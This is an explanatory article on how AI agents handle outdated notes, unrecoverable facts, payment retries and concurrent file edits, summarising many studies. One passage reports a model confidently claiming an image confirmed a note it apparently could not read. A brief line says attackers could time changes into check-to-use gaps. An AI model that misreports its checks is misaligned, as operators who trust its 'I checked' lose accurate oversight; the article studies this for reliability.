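GPT-4o was good at this. When the changes were scattered, it marked 98% of stale notes, and 86% of the notes it marked were stale. It also marked the note about (5,4) in the run described above. So the model could recognise that the note was wrong when asked about it directly, but didn't act on the conflict when choosing where to walk.

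Checking all 64 notes at once helped GPT-4o much less than checking them in batches of ten. It still died in 66.0% of the clustered-change runs, while Claude's death rate of 34.8% was close to its rate with batches. Asking about one note at a time detected slightly more than batches did, but took 64 model calls and about 18,700 tokens per grid, compared with 7 calls and 3,100 tokens for batches.

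Sun and Zhang conclude that auditing notes is consistently safer than trusting them raw across all four models, but their results contain an exception. When cells changed during the run, GLM-5.1 reached the goal in 96.8% of runs with raw notes and died in 3.2%, compared with 93.2% and 4.8% with audited notes. The difference in deaths is only 4 runs in 250. Within each condition, GLM-5.1's success rate is also identical with audited notes, with the single check and with no notes, which would be an unlikely coincidence, so its figures need some caution.

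GPT-4o died in almost a third of the clustered-change runs, even with a good audit. Sun and Zhang believe that it had already caught the relevant notes, since every death on a changed cell came in a run with an audit F1 above 0.9. F1 combines the share of stale notes that a model marks with the share of its marks that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect audit. But a model that misses one stale note in nine and makes no other mistake still scores 0.94, and the missed note could be the fatal one. In the paper's appendix, Sun and Zhang attribute many of the failures to missed notes.

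Two other results support that conclusion better. Giving GPT-4o perfect labels instead of its own made no detectable difference to how often it reached the goal. It also died in 28.0% of runs when it had no notes. Most of the remaining deaths probably came from ordinary bad moves by a model that isn't very good at the game.

### The same grid as a picture

The researchers also showed the models the grid as a coloured image with coordinates printed on each cell, but kept the notes as text. All four models in the table had scored above 0.88 on average when they audited notes against a text grid. With images, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but Claude's score fell by 0.134, GPT-4o's by 0.598, and GLM-5.1's by 0.830, to 0.067.

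GLM-5.1 reported full confidence in all 6,400 of its judgments on grids that changed before the run. In one case, a note marked cell (2,5) as safe when the image showed a dark hole there, and GLM-5.1 wrote, "The image clearly shows that cell (2,5) is light blue". It marked "safe" notes as stale about equally often whether the cell was safe (5.0%) or a hole (4.5%). Claude marked them as stale 1.4% of the time when the cell was safe and 92.5% of the time when it was a hole.

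Sun and Zhang take GLM-5.1's constant rate as a sign that it could recognise the cells but let its notes decide. But a model that couldn't read the image would mark notes at the same rate whatever the image showed. A small navigation test with images, 30 runs per condition, points towards this simpler explanation. With no notes to mislead it, GLM-5.1 never reached the goal in 90 runs, though it had succeeded in more than 83% of its runs with the grid as text. With raw notes, it succeeded in 16 of 90. When GPT-4o had only the image, it also did better with raw notes (12 successes) than with none (4).

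So partly stale notes can be better than an observation the agent can't make out. GLM-5.1 wrongly described the image as confirming the note, when it should have reported that it couldn't tell. GPT-4o expressed doubt in about 30% of its answers on the grids with scattered changes. An agent that works from screenshots needs to express doubt much more reliably when it can't tell, because its operator may take "I checked, and the note is right" as evidence.

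### A stale note with a newer date

When two sources conflict, people often believe the more recent one, and some models do the same. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models tasks such as booking a meeting room. The prompt contained the correct room from a calendar and sometimes an old note with a different room. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, never followed a plain stale note, while the smallest followed one 19% of the time. But when the researchers made the note look as credible as possible, partly by giving it a later date than the calendar entry, Qwen3-8B followed it every time.

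To separate the causes, one experiment varied the note's label, date, source and position in every combination. Giving the note a later date raised the share of stale answers by 56 percentage points on average for Qwen3-8B and by 26 for the smallest model. A date just one day later was enough to cause an increase. The larger models could read the dates correctly, so the later date misled them because they took it into account.

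This can be a reasonable way to treat dates. If a note is newer than the calendar entry, somebody may have changed the room since. But agents' notes easily get dates that are too late. Suppose an agent reads a port number at nine, reads a new one at noon, and at three a compaction writes the nine o'clock value into a summary. The summary is now the newest text about the port, so a model that trusts the latest date will prefer it to the noon reading. A note should therefore include both the time it was written and the time the agent last observed the fact. It also helped when the researchers visibly labelled the stale text as a note, which eliminated Qwen3-8B's sudden shift towards the later-dated value.

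### Working out what an observation means

Sometimes an observation shows only that something has changed, and the agent has to work out the new value. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system in which an agent should archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. The agent starts with a list of which files are locked. Every so often, a background job switches one file between locked and unlocked and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can work this out from the history, which stays in its context, or check with one command.

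The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with and without written reasoning before each command. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. Reasoning lowered that rate to about 2%, whether or not the agent's earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. In episodes twice as long, however, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

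They then tested what happens when a note goes stale. They chose 75 moments for each model at which the agent had correctly written that a file was unlocked, and followed each with an announcement that its lock had switched. These are the numbers of times Qwen3-8B then moved the newly locked file:

| What the agent had | Unsafe moves out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Event history, no notes, no new reasoning | 10 |
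| Event history and stale note, no new reasoning | 31 |
| Event history, stale note and new reasoning | 21 |

The stale note tripled the number of unsafe moves, and reasoning only partly reversed the increase. In all 21 remaining cases, the file's lock had switched before, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In a rerun, numbering the announcements so that the model could tell them apart halved these errors, from 26 to 13. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned, it checked the file before acting in 36 of the 75 cases.

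Giving Qwen3-8B the correct lock values didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test with 400 prompts, the researchers placed a correct table of every file's lock right before the command. The share of attempted moves that broke the rule fell from 49% to 32%, but the model attempted so many more moves that violations rose from 21 to 32. With its own reasoning instead of the table, it committed 3 violations. The model evidently needed to connect the lock's value to the rule as well as know the value.

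But reasoning that reaches the wrong conclusion can lead a model to the wrong action. When Qwen3-8B was given reasoning written for a version of the history in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. It never did so when it used its own reasoning. An agent that reasons from its note and ignores what it has just read will presumably make the same kind of mistake.

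Agents also ignore useful observations when no note contradicts them. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) hid complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, gpt-oss-120b read documentation for a command that would display the solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs. The agent might have avoided the command because using it looks like cheating, so these figures probably overstate how often agents miss legitimate clues. In another benchmark, the model opened or ran 18% of the solutions it discovered at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort.

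### Revising notes from what a user mentions

Some notes describe things an agent can't inspect, such as a user's health, so a later remark may be its only evidence of a change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models revise old beliefs after such remarks. In one example, a user enjoys cycling to work every day and months later mentions having broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should stop planning bike commutes for a while. The models work from later conversation and don't query an environment again, so the results can't show how readily agents believe a file they have just reopened.

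The benchmark has 400 such scenarios with three questions each. One question asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third asks for help, such as a commute plan, without mentioning either fact. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, while GPT-5.4 got 15.7%.

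When both messages concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognised 92% of the outdated facts if asked directly and succeeded on 71% of the requests for help, but resisted only 30% of the questions that assumed the outdated facts were still true. All three figures were lower when it had to infer that a change in one thing affected another, as with the leg and the bike.

Some of the answers the benchmark counts as right go further than the evidence. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives there, although a holiday would also explain the scorpion. When a question assumes the old fact, it is also the user's latest message, so the model has some reason to accept the assumption.

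Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best existing memory system they tested. It retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the questions that took the old fact for granted, but still answered 99% of those wrongly. Their own prototype, CUPMEM, decides which old notes are still valid when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. With GPT-4o mini, it scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% when the same model read the conversation directly, with some unrelated sessions removed to fit its context window. But CUPMEM scored 32% and 43% on the two groups of requests for help, below Gemini's 71% and 55%.

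A single change can also undermine several of a coding agent's notes. If the agent opens a settings file and finds a new server name, it can correct its note about the name. But its notes about the log folder and free ports described the old server, and the settings file contains no information about either.

### Testing a note by acting on it

An agent can also check a note by repeating an action and seeing whether it gets the same result. In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) built a program that does this automatically. It stores each experience as a situation, an action and an outcome. After every action, it looks up the past outcomes of that action in the same situation. If the new outcome was rare or absent among them, the program repeats the action several times, deletes the old experiences and stores the new pattern of outcomes in their place. The model then doesn't have to decide whether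 to believe the outdated memory.

If an action always has the same outcome, one repetition is enough. If chance is involved, the program may need many. Suppose an action has K possible outcomes. To estimate their probabilities with a total error of at most ε, and be right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to repeat the action

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε²

times. With two outcomes, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 220 repetitions, which would tell the agent each probability to within 10 percentage points.

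Yin and Du let GPT-4o agents collect memories and then changed the environment. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent with ordinary memory succeeded in 85% of its 20 rounds before the change. After each of two changes, it succeeded in none, while the same agent with GLOVE succeeded in 85% and 95%. In FrozenLake, the success rates after the changes were 0% without GLOVE, and 75% and 80% with it. GLOVE's repetitions gave its agents extra tries, so part of the gain may come from more practice.

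The method suits actions that an agent can safely repeat from the same starting point, such as reloading a page or rerunning a query, but not sending a payment. GLOVE also tests a memory only when the agent takes the action that the memory describes. If an old note records that a tool fails, the agent may never try the tool again and so never discover that somebody has fixed it. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a related problem, self-reinforcing error, in which an agent acts on a wrong conclusion and its actions produce observations that seem to support it. The paper proposes storing several possible conclusions with a probability for each, so that the agent has a reason to retry an option it once ruled out.

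### The price of removing old notes

Few memory systems check a note before using it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes this validation as "barely a stage at all" in the research it covers. Most systems add each new fact and rely on search to find the right version later.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval and question answering on 892 real facts that changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When a store contained every version of a fact, an ordinary similarity search returned an outdated one first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the top results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. With the sorted results, GLM-4.6's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.7%, but Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 55.8% to 32.9%.

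The cause was the old versions further down the list. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same statement first for each of the 468 test questions, and that statement was the current one 98.9% of the time. One store also kept the outdated versions, and the other had overwritten them:

| | Old versions kept | Old versions overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.4% | 97.9% |
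| Qwen2.5-14B, with dates shown | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6, with dates shown | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the models had no good way to tell which statement was current, so their errors don't show that they favored old information. Adding the year to each statement nearly closed the gap and took almost no extra effort. This works only if the dates are right, and the meeting-room experiment shows what can happen when they aren't.

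To overwrite an old statement, the system first has to recognise that a new one concerns the same fact. Matching names exactly put the current version first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms such as a surname. A program that also matched similar spellings reached 71.4%, compared with 82.7% for perfect recognition. Agents that take notes about files may have an easier job, since a path and a setting name identify a fact better than a surname does.

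A system can also correctly identify outdated facts and then fail to use that information. Graphiti, a memory product that Murshed tested, correctly marked 157 of 179 superseded facts as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use the marks. Putting the valid facts first raised the accuracy of the model that used them from 59.3% to 89.3%. ERASE, a published method that lets a model edit the stored facts, deleted too much when Qwen2.5-14B was the editor. It removed facts that the new statements hadn't mentioned, and for 13.3% of the test facts the search no longer returned any version.

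Murshed warns against overwriting when the history itself matters. It often does in an agent's notes. A system that replaces the note about the noon test run with the three o'clock result could delete the only record of the earlier run.

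## What can no second look recover?

If the overwritten note was the only record of the noon test run, the agent cannot recover the result by looking again. Many other facts are also unrecoverable, however much effort it puts into looking.

### What disappears and what stays behind

Something usually remains, and the agent can infer part of the answer from it:

| Loss | Software case | What remains | What the agent can infer |
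|---|---|---|---|
| A process's memory | A shop's server crashes before saving its latest orders | The crash report and the orders saved earlier | When the crash happened, but not what the unsaved orders contained |
| A brief notification | A warning disappears before the next screenshot | The result of the action that triggered it | Perhaps whether the action worked, but not the wording |
| An overwritten value | Somebody changes a price in a database from $40 to $45 | The new price, and often the date of the last change | The old price, if an earlier invoice shows it |
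| A message consumed by reading | A program takes a job off a queue and then crashes | A shorter queue and any finished work | Perhaps that a job is missing, but not its contents |
| An expired log | A server deletes its logs after 30 days | Newer logs | Whether an error still occurs, but not when it began |
| A reset sandbox | A cloud machine restarts from a clean copy | Whatever the agent committed or uploaded | The last saved version of the work, but not later edits |
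| An effect out of reach | The agent emails a customer | The copy in the Sent folder | That the message went out, but not whether anyone read it |
| Another person's intention | A colleague writes "clean up this folder" | The message | The likely meaning, from the folder and earlier requests |
| The agent's own reason | The agent picks port 8080 and doesn't note why | The setting | Reasons that would fit, but not the actual one |

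Reading something normally leaves it unchanged, but message queues, which programs use to leave jobs for one another, are an exception. Many queues delete a message once the receiving program confirms that it has it. Some services likewise show a new access key only once. An agent that loses either one in a compaction can't read it again, so it should save a message's contents before confirming receipt and put any secret, such as a key, in a password store rather than a note.

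Asking the model later why it chose 8080 doesn't recover the reason, because it can only compose an explanation from the text in its context window. It could explain another agent's choice just as fluently.

Overwritten values are often the easiest to recover, because other programs may have copied them before the change. If a $40 price has been overwritten, an old invoice, last night's backup or an email can still contain it. The agent has to know that such copies exist and check that they weren't made from its own note.

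### Why a missing file proves so little

Suppose an agent has a note that it saved a report as sales.csv, but the file isn't there. The write command may have failed, somebody may have deleted or moved the file, the sandbox may have restarted, or the agent may be looking in the wrong folder. Looking in the folder again gives the same result in every case.

How far the missing file counts against the note depends on how often such files disappear. Suppose 95% of notes like this one are true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent did write the file, given that it is missing, is

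0.95d / (0.95d + 0.05)

where d is the probability that a file has disappeared by now if the agent wrote it. If a cleanup job deletes 90% of such files overnight, the note is still 94% likely to be true. If only 1% of them disappear, the figure is 16%. The agent sees the same folder both times, so it needs to know about the cleanup job before it can draw a conclusion.

Git can settle some of these cases. If somebody committed the file and later committed its deletion, the history shows both events. If the file appears nowhere in the history, either it never existed or nobody committed it.

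An agent's checks should therefore be able to return "unknown" as well as true or false. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a program that runs such a check when a response leaves it unclear whether an action took effect. The program repeats the action only if the result is false, and waits and checks again if it is unknown. Recording what is unknown would also help with notes, because "sales.csv missing, cause unknown" is accurate, while "sales.csv deleted" is a guess that a later reader will take for a fact.

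### How much of the web disappears

Missing web pages are just as ambiguous. Pew Research Center's 2024 study *When Online Content Disappears* counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine error codes, because many other codes can also mean a temporary fault. The study also followed nearly 5 million posts on Twitter in spring 2023, and 6% of them disappeared and later came back.

For the main part of the study, the researchers took just under a million pages that Common Crawl, a web archive, had collected between 2013 and 2023. When they tried to open them in October 2023, 25% no longer existed. The share was 38% for pages collected in 2013, about a fifth for 2021 and 8% for 2023. An agent with a two-year-old link in its notes should therefore expect about a one-in-five chance of finding nothing. Social media posts disappear much faster. By mid-June 2023, 18% of the Twitter posts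 were no longer visible, and half of the posts that disappeared did so within six days.

These figures understate the problem for an agent that needs to know what a page used to contain. Pew Research Center did not measure how many of the surviving pages had changed, so a page that still opens but lists a new price counts as available.

Archives recover some of this. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, stores copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. For *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), its staff looked up the 5.4 million addresses in Pew Research Center's full dataset, which also includes links from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia. About 26% of the addresses were dead: 16% of the full dataset was dead but had a copy in the Wayback Machine, and about 10% was dead with no copy there. Another 18% still worked but had no copy, so they would be lost if the live page went down.

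According to the post's opening summary, about 15% of the dead pages were rescued, but its own table shows that the archive has copies of more than half. Even that share is inflated for recent years, because the archive has absorbed recent data from Common Crawl, the source of the general sample, and so was bound to have copies of those pages. Among dead pages from 2013, only about 38% had a copy.

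Coverage also varies by subject. WS-DL's *The Wayback Machine is now much larger* (2025), a post from a web archiving research group, reports that 45% of stories published by four Arabic- and English-language news outlets between 1999 and 2022 had no archived copy. The share was 21% for stories published since 2013. Coverage of American local news may now be getting worse. According to Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026), publishers have been shutting out the archive because they worry that AI companies could collect their articles from it.

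An archived copy can also lack parts of the original. *PixelConfig* (2026) checked live websites and their latest Wayback Machine copies for a Meta tracking script. About 51% of the scripts found on popular sites and 40% of those on health sites were missing from the copies. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) found that the browser functions used by a page's scripts differed by more than 13% when an archive replayed the page. Both findings concern programs inside pages, so they are weak evidence of how well archives preserve plain text.

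Suppose an agent noted a price of $40 on 14 May, and the archive has copies from 2 May and 3 June. If both show $40, the note is probably right. If the first shows $40 and the second $45, the price changed between those dates, and the agent can't tell whether it changed before or after the 14th. The Internet Archive will normally have no copy of an order confirmation or an account balance, because its crawlers can't get past a login.

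### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent sends a request to pay a supplier $200 and no reply arrives before the timeout. The request may never have reached the payment provider, the payment may have gone through but the reply got lost, or the provider may still be processing the payment.

Suppose that out of 100 such timeouts, 30 requests never arrived, 60 payments went through and 10 are still in progress. What happens next depends on whether the provider has a ledger of completed payments that the agent can query, and whether it accepts idempotency keys. An idempotency key is an identifier the agent attaches to a request so that the provider can recognise a repeat and not pay again.

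| What the agent has and does | Never arrived (30) | Went through (60) | In progress (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key: sends the request again with the same key | Paid once | Paid once | Paid once |
| A ledger: sends again if no payment is listed | Paid once | Paid once | Paid twice |
| Neither: sends again | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid twice |
| Neither: gives up | Not paid | Paid once | Paid once |

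Sending a request again with the same idempotency key also works as a second look. According to Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, if the payment went through but the reply was lost, the server returns the saved result of the original request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* adds that these repeated replies are labeled, so the agent can tell that the first attempt worked. If the original request is still running, the server returns an error, and the agent should wait and retry with the same key.

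The protection lasts only as long as Stripe keeps the key, which is at least 24 hours on the current version of its main interface. Once Stripe deletes the key, reusing it can trigger a new payment. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours, look for the payment in its records and contact support if they can't establish what happened. Even before then, if the original request ended in a server error, retrying with the same key returns the same error, and the agent still has to look for the payment.

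With only a ledger, the agent can rule out the 60 payments that went through. That leaves 40 cases with no ledger entry. In 10 of them the payment is still in progress, so a retry has a 25% chance of paying twice.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking removes this risk unless the provider guarantees a maximum delay. A request that never arrived looks the same as one that the provider will carry out an hour from now, however often the agent checks during that hour. To be certain of paying the supplier in the first case, the agent must eventually resend the request. If it does so within the hour, it will do the same in the second case and pay twice. Waiting longer helps only if the wait outlasts the delay. With a guaranteed maximum, the agent can wait that long, plus any time the ledger needs to catch up, and then trust what it finds.

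If the agent has neither a key nor a ledger, sending again pays the supplier twice in 70 cases, and giving up leaves the supplier unpaid in 30. To minimize expected loss, the agent should send again only if an unpaid invoice would cost more than 2.3 times as much as a double payment. If it has checked a ledger and found it empty, it should send again if an unpaid invoice would cost more than a third as much as a double payment.

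*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a retry is justified only if a valid key protects it or the evidence proves that the original request ended without any effect. An empty ledger therefore doesn't justify a retry, since the payment might still be in progress. The rule is a sensible default for payments, but too strict where a duplicate does little harm, such as a second test run.

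### What agents do after a timeout

Li tested nine models in simulated services, including billing, email, support tickets and software deployment. When a write had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models made a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the write was still in progress, they made a duplicate in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%, because the agent received an ordinary confirmation and had no reason to check.

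Few of these duplicates would have been payments. Li's billing service accepted keys, and the strongest models duplicated such writes in only 1.5% of the runs where a faulty write took effect. Most of the other services didn't accept keys. When Li made them accept keys, the overall duplicate rate among the four models in that experiment fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed write created a duplicate.

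Li also tried making the harness wait before checking. When every delayed write took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right outcome in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right outcome in 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. When every service supported keys and the harness attached them, 94% of runs had the right outcome, and the average run took a minute and a half.

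The strongest models made fewer duplicates when they had no way to check (13%) than when they had one (28–31%). Without a check, they usually asked a human operator, but when they had a check and it found nothing, they accepted that result. Li's simulated operator could see what had happened to every failed write, though, while a real one often has only the same incomplete ledger.

Agents can misuse keys too. Liu and colleagues told models which key belonged to the original request, and in some prompts also showed a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two other OpenAI models chose correctly every time. All three ran with reasoning turned off, so Luna may do better in normal use. A harness can avoid the problem by storing one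 key for each payment and attaching it automatically.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) is a draft proposal for a standard way to send keys over the web. For now, an agent has to check each service's documentation to find out whether the service accepts keys and how long it stores them.

### Turning events into states

A payment is an event, but its ledger entry is a state that an agent can query a week later. Other kinds of records let agents look up other past events in the same way.

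Programs can add entries to an append-only log but can't change old ones. If each entry contains a time and a new value, the agent can find the price on 14 May by taking the last entry before the end of that day. Some message queues work this way and keep messages for a set period after programs have read them. Version control similarly keeps earlier versions of committed files.

A snapshot is a copy of a whole state at one moment, such as a disk image or a screenshot. Snapshots capture what nobody thought to log, but miss whatever happens between them. If a harness takes a screenshot every minute, a notification that stays up for five seconds has a one-in-twelve chance of being captured. The Internet Archive saves web pages on request, so an agent can request a copy of a page when it first relies on it.

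Text takes little storage. An agent that makes 100 tool calls a day, each returning 8,000 tokens, produces a little over a gigabyte of text a year. Copying a 10-gigabyte sandbox after every call would take a terabyte a day, which is why snapshot tools usually store only the parts that changed.

Privacy is harder to deal with. A log that keeps all raw tool output also keeps any passwords, home addresses and private messages it contains. If a customer has a right to get their data deleted, a log that nobody can edit makes that difficult. One workaround is to encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and destroy that key on request. Many companies delete logs after a few weeks, which leads to the case of the expired log in the table.

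All these records also contain only what someone set them up to capture. A log of web requests, for example, won't show which program was using port 80. An agent can reduce this problem by saving raw output instead of its conclusion. If it saves the full list of programs and their ports, it can later use the list to answer questions it didn't have at the time, which it couldn't do with only the note "port 80 is taken".

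Before an agent takes an action that it can't safely repeat, it should record what it is about to do. If it sends a payment first and makes a note afterwards, a crash in between leaves a payment missing from its notes. It should save the key, the amount and the time before sending the request, and add the result later. If it restarts and finds an entry with no result, it can retry with the same key. Stripe gives developers similar advice, and also recommends attaching their own identifier to each payment so that they can find it later.

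An agent that recomputes the key after a crash may get a different one. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent's name, the action, its contents and the current time period, so a key recomputed in a later period would be different and give no protection.

### What belongs in the notes

Let q be the probability that a later decision will depend on some fact. If the agent can look the fact up at a cost of c, a note saves at most qc. If the agent can't look it up, and acting without it would cost L, a note saves up to qL. With q = 1% and the earlier values of $0.03 for a look and $5 for a serious mistake, a note saves at most $0.0003 if the fact can be checked and up to $0.05 if it can't. Carrying a short note costs about $0.001, so only the note of the uncheckable fact is worth having.

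By this reasoning, an agent's notes should mostly contain reasons, commitments and observations that it can't repeat. Everything else needs only a pointer, with the date when the agent last looked. The agent in the running example might write:

> I used port 8080 because 80 was busy. The program list is saved in /logs/ports-0303.txt.
> I told Dana she'd have the summary by Friday.
> At 13:40, during the upload, I saw the warning "disk 98% full". It was gone in the next screenshot.
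> I sent invoice 2231 for $200 on 3 March at 14:02 UTC, but it timed out and I don't know the result. Its key, 2231-a, is valid until 4 March at 14:02.
> The current port is on line 12 of config.yml, which I last read on 3 March at 13:55.

The promise to Dana belongs there even if the agent made it in an email, because an agent that has forgotten the promise has no reason to search its Sent folder for it.

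Anthropic's guidance for Claude Code has moved in this direction. In June 2026, *How Claude remembers your project* listed build commands, debugging insights and architecture notes among the things Claude saves for itself. By October, Anthropic described four kinds of note: facts about the user, corrections and approved approaches, ongoing work with its deadlines and decisions, and pointers to information outside the project. These notes cover reasons, commitments and other people's wishes.

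The list has no clear place for observations that the agent can't repeat. Claude Code now leaves debugging fixes out of memory because Claude can derive them from the code. The code contains the fix, but it may not show that the program crashed only when two users logged in at once, or which other fixes failed. Anthropic allows more in CLAUDE.md, the instruction files that people write. When its checkup tool proposes cuts to such a file, it removes directory layouts and architecture overviews but keeps pitfalls and the reasons for decisions.

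Claude Code also deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but keeps its memory files until somebody removes them. The transcripts contain the raw tool output, so Claude's notes can outlast the evidence for them. Once the transcript of the upload is gone, the only record of the disk warning is a note that can no longer be checked. An agent can prevent this by copying the few lines of output that a note depends on into a file that the cleanup doesn't touch.

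## When does a second look give a wrong answer?

An agent that reopens a configuration file to check a port number can still act on the wrong one. Somebody may change the file just after the agent reads it, or the agent may have opened an old copy, the wrong file, or a page that repeats the agent's own earlier guess.

### Two writers and one file

Suppose an agent wants to turn on detailed logging in config.yml while a colleague is moving the service to another port:

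| Time | What happens | Port in the file | Logging in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent reads the file | 8080 | Brief |
| 10:01 | The colleague opens the file | 8080 | Brief |
| 10:02 | The colleague changes the port and saves | 9090 | Brief |
| 10:04 | The agent changes the logging in its own copy and saves the whole file | 8080 | Detailed |

The agent has undone the colleague's change, and neither gets an error message. If the agent reopens the file to check its work, it finds what it meant to write. Database engineers call this a lost update. It is one case of a flaw security researchers call time-of-check to time-of-use, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it.

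Rereading the file just before saving shortens the gap, but only a version check closes it. A program that controls access to the files gives each one a version number and raises it at every save. The agent read version 7, so it sends its text with an instruction to save only if the file is still at version 7. The colleague's save has raised the number to 8, so the program rejects the agent's save. The agent then reads version 8, adds its logging setting and saves the result as version 9, keeping port 9090. The program has to compare the numbers and save in one indivisible step, or another writer could save between the two.

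Claude Code's editing tool makes a check of this kind before asking the user to approve an edit, comparing the time the file last changed with the time the agent last read it, according to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, a post on a personal blog. The wait for approval can also be long, and the file may change during it. Another blog post, *The Stale World Model Problem in Long-Running Agents*, describes a command-line tool that prepared new text, waited for the user to approve it, and then saved it without checking the file again.

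An edit can also go wrong because another file has changed since the agent read it. If the agent writes port 8080 into a start-up script just after the colleague has changed config.yml, the check still passes because the script's own version number hasn't changed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that rejects a save if any file the agent has read has since changed. STORM returns the current text, the differences and a list of the other outdated files so that the agent can try again.

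STORM was tested on 16 software libraries with missing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, four agents sharing one folder under STORM passed 82.5% of a library's tests on average. Agents that worked in separate copies of the folder and merged them at the end passed 63.8%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the single agent had a higher average than STORM, though STORM passed more tests in total.

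Such a strict rule can block many harmless edits. If an agent has read 50 files and each changes once every 100 hours on average, there is a 39% chance that at least one will change within an hour. Most of those changes probably have nothing to do with the edit.

### Why database transactions fit agents poorly

Databases protect longer sequences of reads and writes with transactions. A transaction's changes take effect together or not at all, and under the strictest setting the result is the same as if the transactions had run one at a time. The database can lock whatever a transaction uses until it finishes, or it can let transactions run without locks and check at the end of each one whether anything it read has changed.

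Both methods suit programs that finish in milliseconds. Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *CoAgent*, point out that an agent's transaction can take minutes because the model reasons between steps. With locks, everyone else waits that long, and if a check at the end fails, those minutes of work are lost. Agents also often work on live systems, where each write takes effect at once and can't be held back until the final check.

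On ten workloads where agents competed for the same state, both methods lost nearly all the speed gained by running agents in parallel. CoAgent instead notifies an agent of a conflicting change, and the agent decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and correctness stayed within 5% of that of the serial runs. But CoAgent relies on the model to recognise which changes matter, and the models in the *STALE* benchmark often failed to do that.

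An agent that only reads can also spread outdated information. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes three runs in which one agent wrote a ticket twice, while another read the first version and passed it on. The system used snapshot isolation, a common database method that checks for conflicts only when an operation writes something, so it didn't check the second agent's read. The paper recommends taking a lock before the read when wasting a model call would be worse than losing the cooperation that the lock prevents.

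### How often agents leave a gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for time-of-check to time-of-use flaws in the work of language model agents, where one tool call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. They started with 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments, then removed those about planted instructions and those with a single tool call. They judged that 56 of the remaining 66 contained a possible flaw of this kind. The study counted tasks in which a change could cause trouble and didn't measure how often such changes would happen.

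In tests with GPT-4o, the average gap between the two calls was 1.77 seconds. If a port changes once every 100 hours on average, the chance that it changes by accident during that gap is about one in 200,000. For a queue that changes every six minutes, the chance is about one in 200. But an attacker may be able to time a change to fall inside the gap.

The researchers tried three remedies. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans. The third remedy joined two tools into one, so the check and the action ran without a model call in between.

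With all three in place, the average gap fell to 0.08 seconds, and the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. These percentages must be based on a narrower count than the hand labels, since 55 of the 66 original plans were labeled vulnerable.

The gap exists because the agent is thinking about what it has read, so joining the tools leaves it no time to think. A version check lets the agent think for as long as it needs and still detects the change.

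Web pages have the same problem, because a page can change after the agent plans an action and before it acts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on coding agents, reports that later work found this flaw in ten open-source browser agents. Many websites offer no version number to check, so the agent may have to look again just before it clicks and once more afterwards.

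### Current facts and an outdated plan

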